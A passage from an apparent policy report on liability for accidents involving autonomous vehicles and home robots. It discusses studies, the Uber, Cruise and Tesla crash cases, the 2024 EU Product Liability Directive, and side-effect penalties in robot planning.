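Evidence about manufacturers' research is more mixed. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, describe two earlier studies in which more liability was associated with more innovation. Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research, but this could be because firms with novel products need more of both. Galasso and Luo's own earlier study, which compared states over time, found that patenting of medical devices fell after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Doctors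 have more reason to buy devices that prevent injuries if they expect to pay for those injuries.

The implant industry had the opposite experience. In the late 1980s many patients had serious problems with artificial jaw joints made by Vitek. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer and still had money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market, including from devices that had caused no trouble.

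Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failure of those products would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It fell less among foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused the decline, rather than a loss of interest in implants. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall, because implants were a small part of their business.

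In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not compare this with the harm from any injuries the lawsuits prevented. Patent counts also don't measure whether a new heart valve is safer than older ones.

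They say the same thing could happen in robotics, because the harm is hard to predict and many of the companies are small enough to go bankrupt. A large company that sells AI models to thousands of businesses might refuse to supply a start-up that builds home robots if one injury could cost more than the start-up would ever pay for the model. This complicates the case for holding "the manufacturer" liable as a single party. Victims benefit from being able to claim compensation from the richest firm in the supply chain, but that firm may respond by no longer supplying robot makers.

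But the 1998 law would be a poor model for robots. DuPont made a general-purpose material and had warned device makers that it was not responsible for testing their implants. A company that trains a robot's base model has far more influence over what the robot does near a child than DuPont had over the implants. Exempting that company from liability would protect the supply of models, but it would release one of the few parties able to correct a learning error. Requiring the robot's maker to carry enough insurance would give the model's supplier less reason to leave the market, and the supplier would still be liable for faults in its own training.

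*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later paper by the same economists, Galasso and Luo, found a milder effect from actual lawsuits. Medical device firms introduced fewer new products in the categories with lawsuits, but the decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow. Liability seems to have harmed innovation most when it threatened a supplier that many firms shared and that could easily do without their business.

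### Drivers who could not sue each other

Starting in 1971, several American states introduced "no-fault" car insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays for his injuries regardless of who caused the crash. People can sue one another only if the injury passes some threshold, so a careless driver is less likely to be sued by the people he hurts.

Earlier studies of how no-fault laws affect road deaths contradicted each other. Landes found that deaths rose, Zador and Lund found that they fell when more years of data were included, and others found no clear effect. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) thought one reason was that states often made insurance compulsory at the same time as they limited lawsuits, and the earlier studies had not separated the two. They therefore compared no-fault states with states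 that had compulsory insurance but still let drivers sue in the ordinary way.

A study using data from 1970 to 1998 found that limiting liability raised road deaths by about 6%, or an estimated 2,400 to 3,200 additional deaths a year. Deaths also rose more where the threshold for suing was higher. But when the analysis included only the years close to each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the loss of data, which is reasonable, though a longer comparison also leaves more time for other differences between states to affect the result.

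Their study also estimated that each percentage-point fall in uninsured drivers increased deaths by 2%, because people who bought insurance then drove less carefully. This is hard to accept, since if those drivers had previously caused deaths in proportion to their numbers, buying insurance would have had to make them three times as dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers may be riskier than average, which would make the implied increase smaller. They found no clear effect of compulsory insurance laws as a whole on deaths, so the study is better evidence about the right to sue than about insurance.

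Liability made some difference to drivers even though they already risk their own lives when they are careless. Someone who sends a robot down a wet staircase doesn't risk his own life, so the prospect of paying for the damage may matter more to him. As with the pilots, this supports holding users liable for the choices they actually make. Few users will control a robot's arm from second to second, as a driver controls his speed.

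The studies best support Bryson's argument from incentives in the case of pilots and drivers, who seem to take more care when they bear more of the cost, but her argument depends least on them. The evidence that manufacturers design safer products under the same pressure is indirect, and the evidence from implants shows that some firms will leave a market instead of making their products safer.

### Uber in Tempe

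On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

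The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, and at its speed, hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash published by DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking system, so the software lost the record of her earlier movement and did not predict that she would enter the car's path.

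| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software reclassified her several times and restarted its tracking |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object |
| Just afterwards | It registered a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan |
| 0.2 | It warned Vasquez that the car was slowing down |
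| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

This was a planning error. The software never correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the software's hard braking in emergencies because it behaved erratically, and had switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. By the time the software recognised the danger, gentle braking was no longer enough, and only Vasquez could have done more.

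The driver was looking down. The authorities said she was watching a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone and the programme was only playing beside her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

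Uber had many chances to prevent the accident. Less than five months before it, the company cut the crew in each test car from two people to one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Its testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, Fortune (2019) reported. People who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised or addressed this risk.

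Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence than the original charge of negligent homicide, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. At the hearing her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge the company. They said they saw no basis for criminal liability but did not explain why in detail. One likely reason is that Uber's failures came from several decisions by different people, which are harder to prove than the conduct of a driver filmed looking at her lap.

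The NTSB's findings do not settle who is liable, because the agency does not assign fault and American law bars people from using its reports as evidence in a claim for damages. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no court decided how much of the loss the company should bear.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's estimate, but braking that early would almost certainly have saved Herzberg. It is less clear whether liability led to these changes, because Uber also faced a federal investigation, bad publicity and an order from Arizona's governor to stop testing, any of which could have been enough.

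### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thought that the person nearest to a failure, as Vasquez was, takes the blame for it despite having little control over what the system did, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

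The description partly fits Tempe. Vasquez was the only person a court punished, and she had no influence over the software, the disabled brakes or the size of the crew. But she could stop the car, and the NTSB thought she would have had time to do so. Whether her control was "limited" depends on how much attention can reasonably be expected of someone whose job is to watch a car drive itself round the same route. If she was watching television, she deserves some blame even by a generous standard. The greater injustice is that nobody else at Uber was held to account.

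Elish's idea also implies a problem with incentives, because a company that can rely on a human to take the blame saves money both by leaving out a safeguard and by not paying for the resulting harm. Uber's reliance on its driver instead of emergency braking is a clear example of the first saving. Evidence for the second is limited because the settlement was private.

### Cruise in San Francisco

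On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

Cruise's cars were supposed to leave the traffic lane after some kinds of collision, because a stationary car can cause another accident or block an ambulance, and to stay where they were after others. The taxi's software misjudged where the woman was at the moment of impact and treated the collision as a blow to the side, so it directed the car to pull over. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that her legs were in view of one camera throughout, but that the software did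 not keep tracking them.

The dragging was a planning error. Pulling over was a sensible rule for most accidents, but it was terrible in this case because the car's model of the world had left out the person underneath. An ordinary driver who had just felt someone go under the car would get out and look. Cruise could have made its cars stay still until they, or an employee watching the cameras, had ruled out that someone was underneath.

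Only Cruise could have prevented the injuries caused by the dragging. The first driver was to blame for hitting the woman, but he had no control over what the taxi did next. Cruise had designed the taxi's software, owned the taxi and supervised it remotely, so it was in effect manufacturer, owner and user. There was no employee behind the wheel to take the blame. In its early statements, Cruise emphasised the other driver's part in the accident and did not mention the dragging. This comes close to an attempt at a moral crumple zone, though the hit-and-run driver really was at fault for the first collision.

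The attempt made matters worse. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In November, within weeks of the accident, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars to change the software that decides how they behave after a collision. No court had awarded damages by then, but Cruise had to satisfy the regulators before it could put its driverless cars back on California's roads.

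Cruise later agreed to three penalties:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator
- $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report

All three penalties, which total about $2.1 million, were for what Cruise had told or failed to tell the authorities, not for the planning error. Press reports put the company's settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million, so liability cost Cruise several times as much as the official penalties. Losing its permits probably hurt the company more than either, because it couldn't carry paying passengers without them.

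General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion in it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident had plainly set Cruise back, but the planning error does not alone explain why the company closed. It is unclear whether the case supports the hope that liability will produce safer robots, because Cruise corrected the fault but then left the market, and its competitors did not have to adopt the correction.

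### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, a system that steers and controls the speed but that the driver has to supervise. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

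McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had exaggerated what the system could do. If they were right, the error was in the conditions under which Tesla let the car operate, more than in any plan the car made.

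In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal.

Manufacturer residual liability, the rule that Guerra and colleagues proposed, would have divided the damages differently. As a careless user, McGee would have owed the whole $129 million, which hardly any driver could pay, and Tesla would have owed nothing. The rule works well if the manufacturer can't affect how careful the user is. But a manufacturer can affect this a great deal through what it promises, how closely it monitors the driver and where it lets the system run. When a design encourages carelessness, holding only the user liable gives the manufacturer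 less reason to improve the design.

The jury's compensatory award alone would give Tesla a weak incentive. In the model described earlier, a manufacturer that bears a third of the loss spends a little over half of what it should on research. The punitive damages more than make up for this by bringing Tesla's bill to almost twice the victims' total loss. If few such cases reach a jury, an award larger than the loss may come closer to the right deterrent than one equal to it. But manufacturers can't predict which case will produce such an award, so the deterrent is erratic.

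McGee does not fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone well, because he could have braked and was pressing the accelerator, which kept the car moving. The jury assigned him most of the fault but still held Tesla partly responsible, which suggests that a moral crumple zone is not inevitable when a court examines the design as well as the driver. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury compared her conduct with Uber's.

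In December 2023, well before the verdict, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that strengthened its warnings to inattentive drivers. The recall followed an investigation by the federal regulator. The verdict therefore can't have caused the change, although pending lawsuits may have made Tesla more willing to accept it. In all three cases, a regulator or investigator was involved before the software changed. Damages may still have had some influence, but none of these cases is a clear example of a company redesigning its machine because a court made it pay.

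### The nearest person to a home robot

The three cars left unusually good evidence because vehicles carry recorders, roads have witnesses, and federal agencies investigate serious crashes. A robot that injures someone in a kitchen may leave only the manufacturer's log. Even in the Tesla case, the plaintiffs had to hire an expert to recover data from the car's computer that the company had said it could not find.

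In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure, which makes the humanoids tested in 30 homes, sued the company, claiming it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Whether or not his claim is true, such warnings matter for liability. If a robot later hurt someone, a written warning from an engineer could show that the manufacturer had foreseen that kind of harm, even if nobody had foreseen the particular accident.

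With a home robot, the owner is the person most likely to end up in Vasquez's position. If the manual tells her to watch the robot whenever children are nearby, the manufacturer can point to that instruction after an accident, just as Uber could point to its driver. She would have less training than Vasquez and no pay, and she probably bought the robot to free up her time. The remote worker who steers NEO through an unfamiliar chore could also be blamed because he was controlling the robot when something broke, even though he sees the room only through its cameras.

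A court could guard against this by asking two questions about any person a manufacturer relies on as a safeguard: whether an ordinary person could have kept up the attention the design required, and whether the person had enough time and information to intervene. In Tempe, the operator probably had enough time and information, but whether an ordinary person could have stayed attentive is open to dispute. A parent cooking dinner while a robot carries cups through the hall usually couldn't keep up the required attention and wouldn't have enough time and information to intervene.

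## What the law now requires of each party

European Union law puts most of the burden on the manufacturer, rather than on someone like the parent who was cooking when the robot hit her child. The main text is the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. A directive instructs the member states to change their own laws, so a victim sues under German or Croatian law, for example, not under the directive itself.

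The new rules cover products that a company first sells or puts into service in the EU from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this start date, one day earlier than in the original text. A robot that reached the market before the start date generally stays under the 1985 rules.

### The manufacturer

Victims have to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A robot can therefore injure someone without being defective, and its manufacturer then owes nothing under these rules. This liability is narrower than the manufacturer residual liability that Guerra and colleagues proposed, which does not depend on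 a defect.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, so the company that trained a robot's base model is also a manufacturer. If a defect in the model made the robot defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from either that company or the robot's maker, and the two can settle their shares afterwards. A small software firm and the robot's maker may agree in advance that the maker will not seek reimbursement from the firm. That could keep some suppliers from leaving the market as the implant suppliers did, though DuPont would have been too large to qualify.

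When courts judge whether a product is safe enough, they must consider "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. The preamble goes further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". On compensation, this is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. But a preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles, and the relevant article makes learning one of several circumstances to consider. A court could still find that a learned habit left the robot as safe as people were entitled to expect.

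The rules on updates may matter more. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale, which describes almost every learning error. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from any of the following, provided that it is within the manufacturer's control:

- software, including updates
- a connected digital service
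- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

A manufacturer keeps control of a robot for as long as it can send updates. Disconnecting the robot would probably not end that control, because software the manufacturer supplied also counts as within its control. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for harm if it leaves a robot unsafe by not providing one. Issuing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. Without that rule, companies would have a reason to delay improvements.

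Manufacturers can't limit what they owe an injured person through disclaimers like those American autopilot makers used with airlines, and member states can't cap the amount. But liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market. This cut-off resembles the American one for old aircraft and gives manufacturers less reason to update old robots.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and many started late. At least four have finished. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from the summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in November, but Reed Smith's count is more convincing because it includes the number and date of Lithuania's act. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product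 Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, the date of Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Victims could lose their claims because of the delay, since EU law does not normally let one private party enforce a directive against another before their country has adopted it. Until then, victims have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

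Another EU law, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, applies before anyone is hurt. It takes effect on 20 January 2027 and has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning. If a learning system performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes near, an independent body must assess it before sale. The controls of such a machine must not take it beyond its defined task and movement space, and the machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions.

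These rules would suit home robots well but may not apply to them. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A manufacturer could argue that a humanoid sold for housework is such an appliance. The same machine sold to a warehouse would clearly be covered by the regulation. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) also complain in *Embodied AI* that the regulation overlaps confusingly with the EU's AI Act, and they consider existing robot rules ill-suited to machines that keep learning.

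### Manufacturers in Britain and the United States

British law still follows the 1985 model, under which a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and its final report is due late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland reported no significant progress there by September.

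In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many states test for a reasonable alternative design, often by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. Some also allow claims based on what an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the European test. Courts have disagreed over whether software alone is a product, though this matters less when a physical robot has hit someone.

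American victims can also usually obtain far more of a company's documents before trial than European victims can, and a jury may add punitive damages, as it did against Tesla. In the case of the robot in the hall, the family could propose a fixed minimum distance from people as the alternative design, but they would need an expert to show that it would have worked and kept the robot useful.

### The owner and the user

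The European Union's directive creates no duties for private owners and users. If their robot hurts someone else, their liability falls under national law and usually depends on whether they took reasonable care. An owner who ignored a maintenance warning, or a user who sent the robot down wet stairs against its instructions, could well be liable to an injured visitor, but a parent who looked away for a minute probably would not be.

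Manufacturers can't shift this burden by printing an instruction. According to the preamble, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers should foresee users' lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. A company that tells parents to supervise its robot at all times should therefore expect a court to treat their inattention as foreseeable. This gives courts a good legal basis for resisting what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

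Neglecting updates is riskier for an owner. If he skips one and the robot then injures him, a court may reduce or refuse his compensation. If the robot injures a visitor, his neglect does not reduce what the manufacturer owes for a defect the robot already had. But if the only thing wrong with the robot was a missing safety update, which the manufacturer had supplied and the owner never installed, the preamble suggests that the manufacturer is not liable. The visitor would then have to claim from the owner, who may have no insurance.

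In that claim, the visitor would have to prove under national law that the owner was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove when AI was involved. It formally withdrew the directive in the second half of 2025, amid wider doubts about over-regulation, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). The EU has therefore made it easier to bring claims against manufacturers but has left claims against owners and users much as they were.

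An owner who retrains a robot could in principle become liable as its manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, takes on a manufacturer's liability. This would apply to a firm that teaches used humanoids new skills and rents them out, but it should not apply to a family that teaches its own robot to set the table.

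Employers have stricter duties than families. EU rules on work equipment require employers to choose machines suited to the job, maintain them and train the workers who use them. If a machine's safety depends on how it was installed, the employer must have it inspected before first use. Employers must also arrange a special inspection after events that could make equipment unsafe, such as modification work or an accident. Legislators wrote these rules with ordinary machines in mind, and the rules don't mention updates that change a robot's behaviour. An employer would be wise to treat such an update to a warehouse robot as modification work.

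Britain has gone furthest in redefining the user's role, but only for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can qualify as self-driving only if a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, becomes its "authorised self-driving entity" and answers to the regulator for how it drives. The scheme's safety principles must be written with the aim of making these cars drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving for what the car does while driving itself.

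Even with this protection, the user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and must take over when the car alerts her to, if the alert gives her enough time. She also keeps a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car. The protection would help someone whom a company had told she could stop watching, but not Vasquez, whose job was to supervise a test car that was not yet ready to drive without her. In 2025 ministers said they planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

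Under an older British law, from 2018, if a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim first and can then claim from the manufacturer. The insurer can refuse to pay an insured person for his own injuries if he failed to install an update that he knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety, but it must still compensate an injured stranger. A law like this would be much better for the visitor in the example above than the EU's rules, but none covers home robots.

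### Tracing the fault

All these rules depend on finding out what happened. Since July 2024 every new car and van sold in the EU has had to carry an event data recorder, which stores figures such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. They show what a car did but not why. In the Tempe crash, for example, only the driving software's logs could show that it had kept reclassifying Herzberg.

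In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots that would cover the second kind of information. The recorder would continuously store what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions. For a robot that learns, the recorder would also need to store which version of the policy was running and what feedback had changed it. Otherwise investigators might learn that the robot chose a narrow gap but not that weeks of praise had taught it to.

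Even good records may not be enough. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) worked through three invented accidents involving a street-cleaning robot, a delivery drone and a robot in a school. They assumed that the defendant cooperates and hands over its documents, training data and logs, and asked what an expert could then prove.

The school robot is about 1.3 metres tall, has arms for gesturing and helps autistic children practise social skills. It adapts to each child, and other pupils can use it in their free time. In two versions of the case, it hits a child and breaks their glasses. It may have failed to detect a child with darker skin, or it may have adapted to some children's behaviour for so long that it responded badly to another child's. In a third version, a pupil comes to prefer the robot to people, and the harm is psychological.

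The family could sue the robot's manufacturer, the suppliers of its AI modules, the provider of its teaching software or the company that runs the service. They could also sue the school, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues think that claim would probably fail because the robot was meant to work without a teacher's supervision. An expert might check whether the child appears in the robot's list of detected objects. If the child is missing from it, a detection failure becomes a plausible cause, but the expert would still struggle to rule out others, such as unexpected behaviour by the children. A robot that uses one neural network to turn camera images directly into movements may have no such list.

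The cleaning robot hits a pushchair parked in front of a similarly coloured advertisement. The defendant might show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light, which would suggest bad luck more than bad design. But courts should be slow to accept such evidence as a defence, because a robot whose safety depends on small changes in the light is arguably defective.

These thought experiments can't show how often real victims would fail. They may also understate the difficulty with home robots, because Fernández Llorca and colleagues expected regulators to forbid learning after certification wherever it could affect safety. The researchers concluded that the law should ease the burden of proof, and the directive adopted two years later does so in two ways.

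First, once victims have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Germany goes further, according to A&O Shearman, and lets courts order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and safety authorities. This could matter when the company that trained the model is not the one being sued.

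The other is a set of presumptions, which the defendant may try to rebut. A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link she alleges is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows such wording.

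### The accident in the hall under EU law

Suppose a German family buys the robot new in January 2027. After the father has praised it for speed for weeks, it cuts a corner in the hall, knocks down his daughter and breaks her wrist. Her parents claim compensation on her behalf.

1. **They establish the damage.** A broken wrist qualifies, as would psychological harm that doctors recognise. A fright alone would not.

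2. **They find a defendant.** If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If there is neither, they can turn to the company that stored and shipped the robot. The shop that sold it becomes liable if it can't name any of these, or its own supplier, within a month.

3. **They obtain the evidence.** A home video that shows the robot moving faster and closer to people than it did at first could make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose the feedback, the updates and the log of that afternoon.

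4. **They argue that the robot was defective.** The public can reasonably expect a home robot to keep clear of children whatever its users praise. If the records are too complex for a firm conclusion, the parents can ask the court to presume a defect by showing that one is likely.

5. **They connect the defect with the injury.** If the court accepts that the robot had learned to pass too close to people, it can presume the link, because a collision is the typical result.

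6. **The manufacturer raises its defences.** It can't rely on the fact that the habit arose after sale, because its own software produced it. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that Germany has kept and Finland excludes. That should fail too, since Amodei and colleagues described how robots neglect whatever their reward leaves out in 2016.

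7. **The court considers the father's part.** His praise does not reduce his daughter's compensation, because only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, could do so. The manufacturer might try to recover part of the money from him under national law, but it would have a weak case if it never told him what his praise was doing.

The claim is most likely to fail at the fourth step. If the girl ran out of a doorway and the robot moved no faster than a careful adult would, a court might decide that the robot was as safe as anyone could expect. She would then bear the loss, even though the robot had learned to leave less room than when it was new. Courts have few judgments on home robots to guide them, so early cases could easily go either way.

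Missing records could also weaken the parents' case, because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose only evidence the manufacturer has. If another law requires a robot to keep a log and there is none, the court presumes a defect. But there may be no such requirement for a home robot that falls outside the Machinery Regulation, so its manufacturer could keep few records and have little to disclose. The parents could still argue that the lack of records makes proof excessively difficult, but they would need some other evidence that a defect was likely.

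They also have to sue before they can force the manufacturer to disclose anything. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises an April 2026 hearing in the German parliament, where the consumer federation's representative asked for a right to disclosure before a lawsuit. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one, because companies would show their evidence early to deter hopeless claims. That is plausible when the evidence favours the company, but a company whose log shows that the robot had been passing closer to people every week has good reason to wait and see whether the family can afford to sue.

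Cost is an even bigger obstacle to small claims. The directive abolishes the old €500 threshold for property damage, so the owner of a €60 vase now has a legal right to compensation if a defect broke it. But hiring a robotics expert to prove the defect would cost more than the vase is worth.

A family whose robot went on sale before 9 December 2026 may not get this far, because the manufacturer can still argue under the old rules that the habit arose after the sale. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that any later "substantial modification or update" may bring a product under the new rules, but the directive's own test is narrower. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, the change must increase or alter the danger in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Continued learning can count as such a change. A manufacturer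 that noted in its first risk assessment in 2025 that praise might make its robot careless could therefore be better protected than one that never considered the possibility.

Finally, the family may win against a company that can't pay. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. Member states may set up funds for victims of insolvent companies, but they don't have to.

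## Limiting what a robot may plan to do

If a robot injures a child and its manufacturer is bankrupt, the family can win its case and still receive no compensation. A limit built into the robot might have prevented the injury. Engineers can have the planner penalize damage, block a dangerous movement just before the motors carry it out, or write a driver's duty of care into the planner. All these methods rest on assumptions that may not hold in a real home or street, and all of them make the robot somewhat slower or less useful.

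### A price on side effects

The formula that led the robot to break the vase could have included a general penalty for changing the environment:

score = task reward − λ × change

Here λ (lambda) is the number of points the robot will give up to avoid one unit of change. Suppose delivering the cup earns 10 points. The short route loses 4 points and breaks the vase, which counts as a change of 1. The long route loses 7 points and leaves a mark on the carpet, which counts as a change of 0.2. The short route then scores 6 − λ, the long route scores 3 − 0.2λ, and staying still scores 0.

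| λ | Short route | Long route | Staying still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Marks the carpet |
| 10 | −4 | 1 | 0 | Marks the carpet |
| 20 | −14 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The two routes score the same when λ is 3.75, and below that the robot still breaks the vase. Above 15, the penalty for marking the carpet exceeds the reward for the errand, so the robot doesn't bring a cup.

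Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a robot banned from making any irreversible change could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. A penalty requires designers to choose λ, which a ban would not, but it lets the robot make the omelette if the reward is large enough to outweigh the loss of the eggs. It still protects the vase, because the few seconds saved by the short route don't outweigh the loss of the vase.

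### Change compared with what?

To measure change, a designer has to choose a baseline, the state of the world with which the robot compares the results of its actions. If the baseline is the room as the robot found it, which is the obvious choice, a home robot might try to stop people from eating their dinner. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once he eats the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

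A designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so it counts as a change for as long as it stays intact. The robot can collect its reward and then undo the change by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

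The third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot receives one penalty for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase breaking two steps after the robot places it on a belt, the software also has to predict what would happen if the robot then did nothing more.

Even this baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driving system stops steering. The system would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash. A humanoid on a staircase has the same problem, because it may fall if its motors stop. Its designers would need a better default, such as standing still with its balance control on.

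### Measuring the change

The designer also needs a measure of how far the world has moved from the baseline. Asking only whether the robot could restore the baseline is too crude, because a robot that has already broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which counts how many possible states of the world the robot has put out of reach:

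change = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

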